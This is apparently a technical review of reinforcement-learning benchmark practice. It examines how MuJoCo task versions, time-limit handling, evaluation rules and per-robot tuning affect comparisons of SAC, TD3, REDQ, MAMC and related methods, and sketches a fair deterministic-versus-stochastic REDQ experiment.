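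- **Action limits.** Two of the PPO versions cut off any action outside the motor's range, and TorchRL's version compresses all actions smoothly into it.

Janssens did not isolate the effect of each difference, so the thesis shows that implementations diverge but not which line of code is responsible.

A detail can also matter on one benchmark and not on another. *Open RL Benchmark* (Huang, Gallouédec and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of PPO that trained its value network on observed rewards alone, instead of the usual blend of observed rewards and the network's own estimates. This lowered scores on Atari games but made no clear difference on MuJoCo tasks, although the altered version had only three runs per task.

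### What changed between versions of the MuJoCo tasks

The number after a task's name is easy to overlook, but it identifies a different task. According to Gymnasium's documentation, the main changes to the robot tasks were:

| Version | Change |
|---|---|
| 1 | Time limit rises to 1,000 steps |
| 2 | Tasks move to MuJoCo 1.50 or later |
| 3 | Users can adjust settings such as reward weights |
| 4 | Tasks move to MuJoCo's official Python interface; Ant loses its contact forces by default |
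| 5 | Contact forces return to Ant without the entries that were always zero; the contact penalty returns by default; robots earn the survival bonus only while upright; Walker2d's two feet get equal friction |

Ant's observation shrinks from 111 numbers to 105 in version 5. Older versions include 27 positions and velocities plus the six contact numbers that MuJoCo reports for each of 14 bodies. One of those bodies is the ground, whose six numbers are always zero, and version 5 drops them. Humanoid's observation shrinks from 376 to 348 for the same reason.

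The reward changes are small by comparison. Older versions also gave the survival bonus on the step in which the robot fell, which added 1 point per episode on Ant and 5 on Humanoid. Walker2d's new friction probably matters more, because the right foot used to slip more easily than the left and a policy may have learned to exploit that.

Papers often leave the task version unclear. Janssens's thesis lists 105 observations for version 4 of Ant, but that is the size for version 5, so Janssens either ran the newer task or copied the number from newer documentation. With the original papers' hyperparameters, 39% of the thesis's results agreed with the published scores, 32% were worse and 30% were better. The original papers used versions 1 and 2, so these figures reflect differences in both code and tasks.

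The same ambiguity affects estimates of the field's progress over time. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) used published learning curves to find how many steps the best method of each year needed to reach a return of 2,000 on HalfCheetah. That number halved about every nine months, but the data span a switch from version 1 to version 2 of the environment, and after 2018 they include papers that do not make the version clear.

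Kleuker and colleagues ran their search over SAC's critics in Brax, which has its own versions of these robots and computes contacts differently. Returns on Brax's Ant are therefore not directly comparable to returns on Gymnasium's Ant.

### When the program treats a time limit as a fall

After a fall there is no future reward, so the critic's target is the last reward alone. At the 1,000-step time limit the robot could have kept running, so the target should still include the estimated value of the next state. Gymnasium now reports the two endings separately, but older programs often received a single "done" signal and treated both as falls.

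A robot that earns 3 points per step and never falls has a true value of 3/(1 − 0.99) = 300 at a discount factor of 0.99. If the code treats reaching the time limit as a fall, it leaves out all future rewards for that transition. When this happens in one transition out of 1,000 and the critic's input doesn't include the elapsed time, the estimate settles near 273. On Reacher, a robot-arm task with a limit of 50 steps, the same error affects one transition in 50 and would reduce a value of 300 to about 101. The error also makes real falls look less harmful, because it lowers the estimated value of staying upright.

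The evidence that mishandling time limits changes rankings is weak. CleanRL's PPO makes this error, and the versions in Stable-Baselines3 and TorchRL avoid it. Yet CleanRL's version did consistently better on one balancing task, the inverted double pendulum. Janssens suspects that the handling of time limits is the reason but did not test this, and CleanRL's developers report that the error has no significant effect on performance.

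### One robot, two simulators

Model-based methods can use task-specific information that results tables don't show. MBPO's released code shortens Ant's observation to the 27 positions and velocities, so the learned model doesn't have to predict contact forces. The code also includes a hand-written rule for each robot that determines when it has fallen in the model's imagined rollouts. A model-free method such as SAC has to learn the consequences of falling from experience. A fair comparison gives SAC the same shortened observations, and readers should know that the fall rule gives MBPO extra information.

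*Can we hop in general?* tested how much results depend on features of the environment. It ran several algorithms with 30 seeds on the one-legged Hopper from Gym and on the Hopper from the DeepMind Control Suite. The Control Suite robot has one more joint, and its episode continues after a fall, so a fallen robot lies on the ground and earns no reward.

On the Gym Hopper, MBPO and ALM, another model-based method, did as well as SAC or better. On the Control Suite Hopper, both earned no reward, while SAC struggled but learned something. The ranking therefore depends on the suite. MBPO failed on the Control Suite Hopper even though it made more updates per step than SAC, an advantage that had inflated its original lead.

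The study also ran the Gym Hopper without ending episodes at a fall. MBPO struggled, while SAC and ALM kept roughly their usual returns, so early termination explains part of MBPO's failure but not ALM's. TD-MPC2, which learns a model and plans with it, does well on the Control Suite Hopper, so the failure doesn't extend to every method that learns a model. All the tested methods came from papers that used the Gym version, so their settings may also suit it better.

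The same switch changed the behavior of DIAYN, which learns without reward by seeking behaviors that a classifier can tell apart. DIAYN found a variety of hops and other movements on the Gym Hopper, but on the Control Suite Hopper it learned to collapse into different static poses, which are easy to distinguish when falling does not end the episode.

### PPO against SAC with thousands of simulated robots

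Simulating thousands of copies of a robot at once on a GPU generates data quickly, which favors PPO because it needs a lot of data but little computation per step. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (Hamed, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2 on 18 Control Suite tasks in a version of MuJoCo that runs on GPUs. SAC and TD-MPC2 generally needed fewer environment steps, but PPO often reached a competitive return in less time.

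The two results summarize the same runs differently. In the plots against environment steps, the main line is the average of six seeds. In the plots against time, it is the best of the six, with the others in a lighter shade. If runs are normally distributed, the best of six lies about 1.27 standard deviations above the average, so the time plots favor whichever method varies most between runs. The comparison also tests the methods as released, because PPO ran with many parallel copies while the other two ran in their usual forms, which people rarely run in parallel.

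SAC's poor reputation in massively parallel simulation came partly from a mismatch between declared and useful action ranges, which Antonin Raffin, who maintains Stable-Baselines3, described in 2025. Some tasks in Nvidia's Isaac simulator declare action limits as wide as ±100, although useful commands lie within a few units of zero. PPO starts by sampling actions from a normal distribution centered on zero with a standard deviation of about 1, so the limits barely affect it. SAC scales its actions to the declared range, so at the start of training it sends mostly extreme commands.

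Raffin narrowed the limits to the range that a trained PPO policy used, and SAC began to learn. Retuning SAC for speed helped further. The earlier failures were therefore weak evidence about whether SAC's way of learning suits parallel simulation. Hamed and colleagues cite Raffin's work as a sign of progress in scaling up SAC, but describe the question as still open.

### Which number represents a run

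Researchers also have to choose which episodes to score. Huang and colleagues reviewed influential papers and found that some report returns from training episodes, while most pause training and run test episodes with exploration switched off. The papers rarely justify their choice, and a few older ones do not specify what the vertical axis of their plots shows.

Sampled actions lower a policy's return when precise movements matter. At their default settings, SAC and TD3 lose a similar amount of return from this noise. A Gaussian action distribution at SAC's target entropy has a standard deviation of about 0.09 per motor, compared with 0.1 for TD3's exploration noise. Scoring SAC with sampled actions and TD3 without noise would therefore be unfair to SAC.

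The Baselines version of DDPG ran only part of a test episode after each round of training, so one complete episode could span several policies. Henderson and colleagues changed this to ten complete episodes with a single policy.

Best scores and average scores can give opposite rankings. Henderson and colleagues ran two implementations of TRPO on Hopper. The Baselines implementation had a higher average return than rllab's (2,965 versus 2,021), but rllab's had the higher maximum return (3,229 versus 3,034).

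Ranking methods by their maximum score favors unstable ones. Suppose two methods have both stopped improving at the same average return, and each is evaluated 100 more times. If the standard deviation of the evaluations is 200 points for one method and 50 for the other, their expected maximums are about 500 and 125 points above the average. The less stable method then appears to lead by about 375 points.

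Smoothing a curve has the opposite effect, because it averages away the peaks and hides how unstable a method is. A maximum from a smoothed curve is therefore not comparable with one from a raw curve. Huang and colleagues found that several papers mention smoothing without describing it, or appear to smooth without mentioning it.

When researchers combine MuJoCo tasks, they often rescale each task so that the lowest score in the study is 0 and the highest is 1. The ranking of two methods can then depend on a third. Suppose A scores 4,000 on Ant and 2,000 on Hopper, B scores 3,000 and 2,800, and the worst method scores 0 on both. A's rescaled average is 0.86 and B's is 0.88. If a new method scores 5,600 on Hopper and between 0 and 4,000 on Ant, A's average falls to 0.68 and B's to 0.63. A now ranks above B, although their own scores have not changed.

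### Scores copied from other papers

A baseline score copied from another paper reflects that paper's code, simulator version and evaluation rules. Henderson and colleagues compared maximum returns for TRPO on HalfCheetah after 500 training rounds. Three papers reported 2,889, 4,734 and 4,855, while Henderson and colleagues' own runs gave 5,197 with rllab and 1,046 with Baselines. A new method that reached 4,000 could appear to beat TRPO or lose to it, depending on which figure was copied.

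Reading scores off published curves also adds error. Dorner found that Atari learning curves rarely reached the maximum scores in the same papers' tables. The shortfall was second largest for DQN, the earliest method in the comparison, so scores read from curves may overstate later progress.

Copying also lets a line of research skip a baseline. *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (Korkmaz, 2026) documents a case on Atari, not MuJoCo. DrQ, a 2021 method, adds image augmentation to a dueling network, a 2016 design that estimates the value of a situation separately from the advantage of each action. DrQ's inventors reported gains of 82% over DER, the retuned Rainbow, and 35% over the related method OTR, but they did not compare DrQ with a plain dueling network.

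Korkmaz trained that missing baseline with DrQ's hyperparameters on the 100,000-step benchmark. DrQ's published median score was only 11% higher than the baseline's. The baseline, a 2016 method, did 15% better than the lower DrQ score that Agarwal and colleagues got when they reran DrQ. Korkmaz attributes the omission to an assumption that the methods with the highest scores after 200 million frames would also be the strongest with little data.

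The result depends partly on the summary statistic. The dueling network had the highest median score of the seven older methods, at 0.23 of human level, and the next best had 0.09. By mean score it came third, at 0.29, behind double Q-learning at 0.32 and C51 at 0.31. All the baselines used hyperparameters from the DrQ paper, which DrQ's inventors had chosen for a dueling network, so the other six may have been at a disadvantage.

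The benchmark's choice of games has a similar bias. According to Korkmaz, the group that introduced SimPLe selected the 26 games from the full set because either SimPLe or Rainbow did well on them. A method that does best on the other games is at a disadvantage, however carefully later researchers run the comparison.

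## Do stochastic policies beat deterministic ones when other settings are matched?

Published comparisons do not show that stochastic or deterministic policies are generally better on the five standard robots. With matched settings, SAC (stochastic) beats TD3 (deterministic) on HalfCheetah, but most of the other results rest on too few runs to separate the two methods. When researchers credit stochastic policies with a larger win, the methods they compare usually also differ in how many networks they train, how often they update the actor, or which settings they use for each robot.

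### Two papers that each reported a win

SAC and TD3 both appeared in 2018, and Ball and Roberts note that each method's inventors claimed it outperformed the other. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) reported that SAC matched competing methods on the easier tasks and beat them by a large margin on the harder ones. Fujimoto and colleagues reported that TD3 matched or beat every other method, including SAC, on all seven of their tasks.

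Each group ran the other's released code, so a faulty reimplementation cannot explain the contradiction. The two comparisons differed in other ways:

| | SAC paper | TD3 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per method | 5 | 10 |
| Testing | 1 episode every 1,000 steps | 10 episodes every 5,000 steps |
| SAC's updates per environment step | 4, according to Fujimoto and colleagues | 1 |
| SAC's critic target | uses the lower of two critics | older version without this rule |
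| Humanoid tasks | two | none |

The SAC tested in the TD3 paper was therefore weaker than the version its inventors published. Fujimoto and colleagues acknowledge this in their supplement. They attribute some of the discrepancy to fewer updates and shorter training, and add that the newer version of SAC is competitive with TD3 on most tasks.

The effect is large on Ant, where the TD3 paper's table gives SAC a return of 655 after a million steps. Ball and Roberts list 3,845, the score that SAC's inventors published with their code for the same number of steps. Using that score shrinks TD3's lead from about 3,700 points to about 500.

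The comparison in the SAC paper was also uneven, because Haarnoja and colleagues tuned SAC's reward scale separately for each robot. This scale acts as the inverse of the temperature. When it is too small, the policy stays almost uniformly random, and when it is too large, the policy becomes nearly deterministic and gets stuck in poor behavior. TD3 used the same settings for every robot, except that it began with 10,000 random steps on some and 1,000 on others. Haarnoja and colleagues later compared SAC with a temperature hand-tuned for each robot to SAC with a learned temperature. The learned temperature worked well on every task, so SAC's good results do not depend on this tuning.

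The SAC paper also compares SAC with a deterministic variant on the rllab version of Humanoid. Across five runs of each, the deterministic variant's final performance varied much more. The paper concludes that learning a stochastic policy with an entropy bonus can "drastically stabilize training". But the variant closely resembled DDPG with a second critic, and its description includes neither TD3's target noise nor its delayed actor updates. The test therefore shows that SAC was steadier than an improved DDPG, but it doesn't compare SAC with TD3.

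### What random actions do to the objective

Haarnoja and colleagues note that when the program sees the simulator's full state, the policy with the highest expected return is deterministic. Researchers also usually test SAC with its mean action, which makes the tested policy deterministic. Any advantage of a stochastic policy on these benchmarks must therefore come from how it changes training.

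Ball and Roberts worked out part of this effect. Take a single motor, and let $\mu(s)$ be the action of a deterministic policy. A stochastic policy with the same mean and a fixed standard deviation $\sigma$ picks $a = \mu(s) + \sigma\xi$, where $\xi$ is a standard normal random number. The two objectives are

$$
J_D = \mathbb{E}_s\big[Q(s,\mu(s))\big], \qquad
J_R = \mathbb{E}_s\,\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[Q(s,\mu(s)+\sigma\xi)\big].
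$$

For small $\sigma$, a Taylor expansion approximates the critic near the mean action:

$$
Q(s,\mu+\sigma\xi) \approx Q(s,\mu) + \sigma\xi\,Q'(s,\mu) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\xi^2\,Q''(s,\mu),
$$

where the primes mark derivatives with respect to the action. Since $\xi$ averages zero, the middle term vanishes on average. Since $\xi^2$ averages one, the last term leaves

$$
J_R - J_D \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[Q''(s,\mu(s))\big].
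$$

A well-trained actor chooses actions at a peak of the critic, where $Q''$ is negative, so the stochastic objective $J_R$ is lower than the deterministic one, $J_D$. One sentence in Ball and Roberts swaps the two labels, but their formula and next sentence have the correct order.

The loss from noise is larger when the peak is sharper. Suppose a critic has a narrow peak of height 100 with a second derivative of −400, and a broad peak of height 95 with a second derivative of −40. Without noise, the narrow peak is better. With noise of $\sigma = 0.2$, the narrow peak loses 8 points and the broad one loses 0.8, so their averages are 92 and 94.2, and the broad peak is better.

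TD3 adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the next action when computing the critic's target, so over many updates the critic learns the average value of a small region around that action. If the critic overestimates one action, averaging over its neighbors reduces the error that reaches earlier states. SAC gets the same averaging by sampling the next action from its policy.

At the same curvature, though, TD3's target noise smooths about five times as strongly as SAC's randomness, because the smoothing term grows with $\sigma^2$ and SAC's $\sigma$ is only about 0.09 at its default target entropy. SAC's randomness also varies from state to state, unlike TD3's.

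TD3 and SAC are closer in how they explore. Ball and Roberts calculate that TD3's exploration noise has an entropy of about −0.88 per motor, close to SAC's default target of −1. TD3 can thus be seen as a policy whose entropy is fixed near the level SAC targets on average.

#### Why SAC needs the entropy bonus

By the same formula, the slope of $J_R$ with respect to $\sigma$ is about $\sigma\,\mathbb{E}[Q'']$, which is negative at a peak. Without an entropy bonus, training would therefore keep shrinking $\sigma$. Ball and Roberts observed this on HalfCheetah with SVG(0), an earlier method that resembles SAC without the entropy term. The policy's variance quickly fell towards zero, so SVG(0) effectively turned into DDPG.

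Switching from a deterministic to a stochastic policy therefore achieves little by itself on these robots. SAC is distinctive in combining a stochastic policy with some pressure that keeps it random.

#### How much does target noise matter?

Fujimoto and colleagues measured the contribution of each part of TD3 by removing the parts one at a time. The table gives the average return over the last ten evaluations of ten runs.

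| Task | Full TD3 | Without target noise | Without the lower of two critics | Without the actor delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,533 | 8,988 | 9,793 | 9,591 |
| Hopper | 3,305 | 2,393 | 1,837 | 2,407 |
| Walker2d | 4,565 | 4,034 | 2,579 | 4,696 |
| Ant | 4,185 | 4,155 | 850 | 3,754 |

Removing the target noise reduced the return by 28% on Hopper, 12% on Walker2d and very little on Ant. Removing the lower-of-two rule reduced it by 80% on Ant and 44% on both Hopper and Walker2d. The table has no standard deviations, so the smaller differences may be noise. Still, the lower-of-two rule had by far the largest effect, and current versions of SAC and TD3 both use it, which makes it less surprising that they perform similarly.

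### The matched test of SAC and TD3

Ball and Roberts then compared SAC and TD3 in one code base. Both methods used three hidden layers of 256 units, a learning rate of 0.0003, the same replay buffer, target networks that moved 0.5% of the way toward the trained networks at each update, and one critic update per environment step. Each method kept the settings specific to it, so TD3 still updated its actor only every second step.

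The paper describes five runs per method and compares final performance with Welch's t-test. A positive t-value means SAC did better. The last column converts each t-value into the performance gap in standard deviations across runs, assuming five runs per method.

| Task | t | p | Higher average | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4.29 | 0.009 | SAC | 2.7 |
| Hopper | −2.92 | 0.029 | TD3 | 1.8 |
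| Walker2d | 1.59 | 0.155 | SAC | 1.0 |
| Ant | −0.48 | 0.653 | TD3 | 0.3 |
| Humanoid | 1.29 | 0.29 | SAC | unclear |

The Humanoid gap is unclear because its t-value and p-value do not fit five runs of each method. With that t-value, five runs of each would give a p-value of at most about 0.27. The experiment's description also lists only the other four robots, so the Humanoid test may have used fewer runs.

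At the 5% significance level, SAC scores higher than TD3 on HalfCheetah and lower on Hopper. After a Bonferroni correction for five tests, only the HalfCheetah difference remains significant, and only barely.

Ball and Roberts accurately describe the results on Ant and Walker2d as statistically indistinguishable, but the methods may still differ, because a test with five runs each usually misses a gap of one standard deviation. On Walker2d, SAC's observed lead was about one standard deviation. The 95% interval for the true gap runs from about half a standard deviation in TD3's favor to 2.5 in SAC's, so the data are compatible with both a tie and a large advantage for SAC.

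Showing that two methods are equal requires a different test and many more runs. The researcher chooses a margin too small to matter, then tests whether the gap lies inside it. If the true gap is zero and the margin is half a standard deviation, an 80% chance of showing this takes about 69 runs per method.

The evidence is stronger on HalfCheetah, because Colas and colleagues ran each method 192 times and also found SAC ahead there, by 0.93 standard deviations. The gap of 2.7 in the matched test is therefore probably an overestimate. Part of the gap could also come from network depth. Ball and Roberts repeated their runs with two hidden layers instead of three, and found that the third layer made a marked difference on HalfCheetah, improved SAC on Hopper and changed little elsewhere.

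They also found that TD3 learned faster than SAC on Ant and needed less computation, partly because it updates its actor half as often. TD3 would therefore rank somewhat higher in a comparison at equal training time than it does in these tests.

#### Discarded runs

Ball and Roberts report that their TD3 code keeps failed seeds, whereas the original code discards them. They suggest this may be why their TD3 did not always beat the published scores, especially on unstable robots such as Hopper and Walker2d. In their tables, their TD3 scored 4,181 on Walker2d and 5,700 on Ant, while the original code scored 4,683 and 4,372.

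Discarding failed runs can change results substantially when runs fall into clusters. If nine runs end at 3,500 and one at 500, dropping the failed run raises the average from 3,200 to 3,500 and reduces the standard deviation from about 950 to zero. The remark rests on an online discussion, and Ball and Roberts do not estimate how many runs were affected, so it is a reason to be cautious about copying old TD3 scores, not proof that they are wrong.

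### Why did a deterministic ensemble lose to REDQ?

MAMC, the multi-actor multi-critic method from Wu and colleagues, is a useful test case because it trains deterministic policies with a critic ensemble as large as REDQ's. It has ten actors and ten critics. To compute a target, it adds noise to each actor's proposed action for the next state and takes the 0.2 quantile of the ten critics' estimates, which lies between the second and third lowest. It then takes the median of these results over the ten actors.

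MAMC also uses the ensemble to explore. It scores each actor on "skill", the estimated value of its actions, and "creativity", how much the critics disagree about those actions. It keeps the top three or so actors and picks one at random for every environment step. For testing, it uses the single actor with the highest skill.

Wu and colleagues compared MAMC with TD3, SAC, REDQ and DARC, a deterministic method with two actors and two critics. They gave each method ten runs of 300,000 steps on the five robots, with ten updates on every batch. At the end, MAMC significantly beat TD3 on Ant and Humanoid and SAC on Ant. It did not beat REDQ on any robot and lost to it on HalfCheetah and Humanoid.

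They say the losses to REDQ are mainly due to the use of a deterministic policy, citing earlier work on the potential of stochastic policies. Their results could support that explanation only if the two methods were otherwise alike.

#### What else differed

The amount each network trains differs widely, even though the number of updates per batch is the same. The update counts below are the ten updates multiplied by the number of networks and divided by the actor's delay.

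| | TD3 | SAC | REDQ | MAMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | deterministic | stochastic | stochastic | deterministic |
| Actors and critics | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 10 | 10 and 10 |
| Critic-network updates per step | 20 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Actor-network updates per step | 5 | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| Actor learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 |
| Chosen for each robot | nothing | temperature | target entropy | nothing |

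REDQ and MAMC make the same number of critic updates, but MAMC makes 100 times as many actor updates. Wu and colleagues lowered MAMC's actor learning rate by only a factor of three to compensate for the missing delay in actor updates. In Chen and colleagues' tests, extra actor updates made REDQ worse on Hopper and Humanoid. MAMC did worse than REDQ on Hopper at 100,000 and 200,000 steps and on Humanoid at 300,000, which is consistent with those tests, although MAMC is a different method.

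The per-robot settings also favored the stochastic methods. REDQ used the same ensemble settings on every robot but varied its target entropy. The target was −1 on Hopper (SAC's default rule would give −3), −2 on Humanoid (−17), −3 on HalfCheetah and Walker2d (−6), and −4 on Ant (−8). REDQ's policy therefore had to stay much more random than the default on Humanoid, where it beat MAMC. MAMC used the same exploration noise on every robot.

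SAC used a fixed temperature of 0.05 on Humanoid and 0.2 elsewhere, rather than the learned temperature that is now standard. DARC also had a setting that varied by robot.

MAMC's own quantile shows how much such a choice can be worth. Wu and colleagues tried several quantiles on two robots:

| Robot | Quantile 0.2 (used in the comparison) | Quantile 0.4 | Quantile 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 8,153 ± 1,115 | 9,191 ± 1,043 | 9,466 ± 1,256 |
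| Walker2d | 4,324 ± 1,038 | 3,385 ± 1,039 | 1,406 ± 561 |

A quantile of 0.5 scored 16% higher on HalfCheetah, one of the two robots on which REDQ beat MAMC. If MAMC had used a separate setting for each robot, as REDQ did, it might not have scored lower there. A lower quantile makes the critics' value estimates more conservative, and the best level of conservatism depends on the robot, as it did for TQC and AQE.

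The rules for combining critics also differ in how low their estimates tend to be. If the critics' errors are independent and normal, the lower of two random critics is on average 0.56 standard deviations below the true value, and the 0.2 quantile of ten is about 0.73 below it. REDQ also trains its actor on the average of all ten critics, whereas each MAMC actor trains on one critic at a time, in rotation.

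Tuning, however, favored MAMC. Wu and colleagues chose its ten actors and ten critics after trying 2, 5, 10 and 15 of each on three of the test robots. The four baselines kept the settings their inventors had suggested, which the inventors chose without repeated updates on one batch. This advantage makes MAMC's losses to REDQ more notable, but it does not show that the type of policy caused them.

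#### How firm are the two losses?

The statistical evidence for the losses is weaker than the win-loss count suggests. Wu and colleagues call their test a rank-sum test in one place and a signed-rank test in another. Their smallest p-value is 0.000977, or 1/1,024, which only a one-sided signed-rank test on ten pairs can produce. That test pairs each run of one method with a run of the other, but the runs have no natural pairing.

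The test is also one-sided. Because the comparison counts significant results in both directions, two equally good methods would get a win or a loss about 10% of the time, twice the stated 5%. Doubling the p-values corrects this. REDQ's wins then have p-values of about 0.02 on HalfCheetah and 0.08 on Humanoid, and neither is significant after correcting for five robots. MAMC's wins over TD3 and SAC on Ant remain significant, with p-values of about 0.002 and 0.004.

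The firmest results in the experiment are wins for MAMC, a deterministic method, over SAC, a stochastic one, and over another deterministic method. These wins do not show that deterministic policies are better, because MAMC trains five times as many critics and ten times as many actors as SAC.

A direct test would be to run REDQ with a deterministic actor and target noise, keeping its ten critics, single actor update and random critic pairs. This is feasible because REDQ can run on top of TD3, but the comparison by Wu and colleagues doesn't include it.

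### What happens when SAC loses its entropy bonus?

The best available test of the entropy bonus takes it out and replaces it with another source of randomness. Nishimori and Parmas (2026), in *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces*, removed the bonus from SAC's critic target, removed the learned temperature, and changed the actor's objective. SAC's actor maximizes the average value of its sampled actions. Their method, ReMAC, maximizes the expected value of the best of $M$ sampled actions:

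$$
\mathbb{E}_{a_1,\dots,a_M \sim \pi(\cdot\mid s)}\Big[\max_{m} Q(s,a_m)\Big].
$$

With $M = 1$, this is an ordinary stochastic policy without an entropy bonus, and near a peak the random spread of its actions only lowers its value. With $M > 1$, a wider spread can help because only the good samples count. Nishimori and Parmas proved that when $\sigma$ is small and the mean action is not at a peak or other flat point, maximizing the objective increases $\sigma$. Unlike with an entropy bonus, the deterministic optimal policy still maximizes the objective.

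One study compared ReMAC with SAC and PPO on seven tasks in Brax, with ten runs of three million steps for each method. ReMAC with $M$ of 2, 4 or 8 reached returns comparable to SAC's and, on most tasks, did at least as well as with $M = 1$. On six of the seven tasks, the policies stayed more random with $M > 1$ than with $M = 1$, though less random than SAC's.

This suggests that the entropy bonus is not essential to SAC's performance, and that some lasting randomness may help a little. However, Nishimori and Parmas call the experiment a proof of concept and do not test whether the returns are equal. They also scored policies by their sampled actions, which is Brax's default. This probably lowers SAC's return more than ReMAC's, because SAC's policy is the most random of those compared. SAC might score higher than ReMAC if both were evaluated by their mean actions. ReMAC also needs more computation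 per step, because the critics evaluate 8 or 16 actions for every state.

### FastTD3 and FastSAC swapped places after retuning

The clearest recent case of a ranking that changed with the settings comes from simulators that run thousands of robots in parallel. *FastTD3* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, May 2025) adapted TD3 to such simulators, using batches of 32,768 transitions, a critic that predicts a distribution of returns, and between 128 and 4,096 parallel robots. It made two to eight updates each time all the robots moved one step, so its update-to-data (UTD) ratio was between 1/16 and 1/2,048.

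The FastTD3 paper argues that training thousands of robots in parallel should suit deterministic policies. TD3 exploits a critic well but explores poorly, and robots in different states supply some of the variety that its own exploration lacks. The paper also applies the same recipe to SAC, a stochastic method, and calls the result FastSAC. FastSAC trained much faster than ordinary SAC, but it was unstable and slower than FastTD3. The paper suggests this may be because maximizing entropy is difficult when a robot has many joints.

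A reader could have concluded that deterministic policies are better for humanoid robots. In December 2025, however, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues published *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025), in which a retuned FastSAC slightly outperformed FastTD3 on several walking tasks. It also did better on a long dance that the robot had to imitate. They changed the following settings, among others:

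- **Randomness.** The old code allowed a standard deviation of up to $e^2$, about 7.4, before squashing the actions into range. The new limit is 1. The temperature starts at 0.001, so the entropy bonus is small at first.
- **Target entropy.** The new target is 0 for walking and minus half the number of action dimensions for imitating motions. Both are more random than SAC's usual default.
- **Critics.** They added layer normalization and built the target from the average of the two critics instead of the lower one.
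- **Regularization.** They cut weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, from 0.1 to 0.001.

They also ran FastSAC with its May settings on the new tasks, and the new settings did better, so the improvement came from the configuration rather than a new kind of policy. The reversal is a looser comparison because the two papers use different robots and tasks. FastTD3's settings also changed. Its exploration noise had a standard deviation of up to 0.4 in May, but between 0.01 and 0.05 in the later paper.

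Seo and colleagues hypothesize that FastSAC leads because it explores better. This is plausible, since they trained the robots under random pushes, friction and terrain, where one fixed level of noise may not suit every state. But the May results seemed to support the opposite explanation equally well, and both explanations were proposed after the results were known.

The two papers also show why matching a single setting does not guarantee fairness. In May, without layer normalization, Seo and colleagues found that using the lower of two critics' estimates usually worked better than averaging them. In December, with layer normalization, averaging worked better for both FastSAC and FastTD3. A researcher who combined the critic rule from one experiment with the normalization from the other would hurt the performance of both methods, perhaps unequally.

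Even the reward function can be tuned for one method. In the May experiments, FastTD3 and PPO learned very different gaits from the same reward, which earlier researchers had adjusted for PPO. FastTD3's gait had abrupt arm movements that made it unusable on a real robot. With stronger penalties, FastTD3 walked smoothly, but PPO trained slowly and its policy walked too slowly. Two policies can therefore earn similar returns even when only one is useful.

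#### A new stochastic method in 2026

*FastDSAC* (2026) introduced another stochastic method for parallel simulation and tested it on 35 tasks. The method matched or beat FastTD3 and standard FastSAC, with its clearest gains on tasks that require precision or balance, such as handling a basketball or inserting an object. On running and sliding tasks, it learned more slowly than FastTD3 at first but ended with higher returns.

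The paper attributes the gap to deterministic policies' difficulty in exploring complicated movements. The results only partly support this. FastDSAC also beat FastSAC, which is stochastic, so being stochastic cannot be the whole reason for its success. FastDSAC differs in having a mechanism that controls where the policy uses its randomness. It also started more slowly on running tasks, so a researcher who stopped training early would rank FastTD3 first there.

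### "Stochastic" covers many policies

*Deconstructing Actor-Critic* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the distinction between deterministic and stochastic policies may be too coarse. The study tested actor-critic components in more than 33,000 experiments on one control problem from a drinking-water plant. The program sets three parameters of a conventional controller, which then drives a pump for 55 simulated seconds. The program's reward depends on how closely the water flow followed its target.

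They point out that adding Gaussian noise to a deterministic policy is equivalent to using a Gaussian policy with fixed variance. TD3 therefore behaves as a stochastic policy while collecting data, but it cannot adjust its own randomness. On this view, the questions for exploration are whether learning the variance helps and which kind of distribution the policy should use.

The type of distribution strongly affected their results. They compared Gaussian policies, squashed Gaussians (the usual choice in SAC), the heavier-tailed Student's t distribution, and the beta distribution, which stays within fixed limits. Beta policies gave the best combination of high reward and low variation between runs, while squashed Gaussians did poorly.

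The results also depended on the number of actor updates per step. With one update, beta policies often took two to three times as many steps to converge as Gaussian ones. With ten, the difference in speed largely disappeared. The extra updates made the final results of beta policies better and steadier, but made Gaussian policies less steady. A comparison at one update per step would therefore favor Gaussian policies on speed, while one at ten would favor beta policies on nearly everything.

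Shah and colleagues also found that inaccurate critics were a major cause of unstable runs. Larger critics reduced the differences between runs for every kind of policy, as did mixing the observed reward into the actor's update. This agrees with the TD3 ablation, where the rule for combining critics mattered more than the noise.

These findings may not carry over to the MuJoCo robots, because the water task lasts only one step. Each action earns its reward immediately, so the critic never learns from its own estimates of later states, and overestimation cannot spread from one state to another. There is also no next action for TD3's target noise or SAC's sampling to smooth. The action has three dimensions, compared with 17 on Humanoid. The study is better evidence about how the form of the policy and the number of actor updates interact than about which method would perform better on a walking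 robot.

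## How is a fair comparison designed, and what does it cost?

Where MAMC performed worse than REDQ, Wu and colleagues blamed MAMC's deterministic policies, but they did not test this directly by running REDQ with a deterministic actor. A careful version of that test on the five standard robots would take about 1,200 training runs.

### Two versions of REDQ

REDQ runs on top of TD3 as well as SAC, so the two versions, or arms, differ mainly in the critics' target:

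$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{stochastic:}\quad & y = r + \gamma\Big[\min_{i\in\mathcal{M}} Q_{\bar\theta_i}(s',a') - \alpha\log\pi_\phi(a'\mid s')\Big], && a'\sim\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid s') \\
\text{deterministic:}\quad & y = r + \gamma\min_{i\in\mathcal{M}} Q_{\bar\theta_i}(s',a'), && a'=\mu_\phi(s')+\epsilon
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is a random pair of critics and $\epsilon$ is TD3's target noise. Both arms train the actor on the average of all ten critics, and the stochastic arm adds its entropy bonus. TD3 also takes $\mu_\phi$ from a slowly updated copy of the actor, but this design omits the copy from both arms because REDQ already updates its actor only once for every 20 critic updates.

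Of the five meanings of fairness, "identical settings" fits best because the question is about one component. The two arms can't share every setting, though, so the design fixes the structure of both, gives each the same budget for tuning everything else, and then runs one configuration per arm on all five robots.

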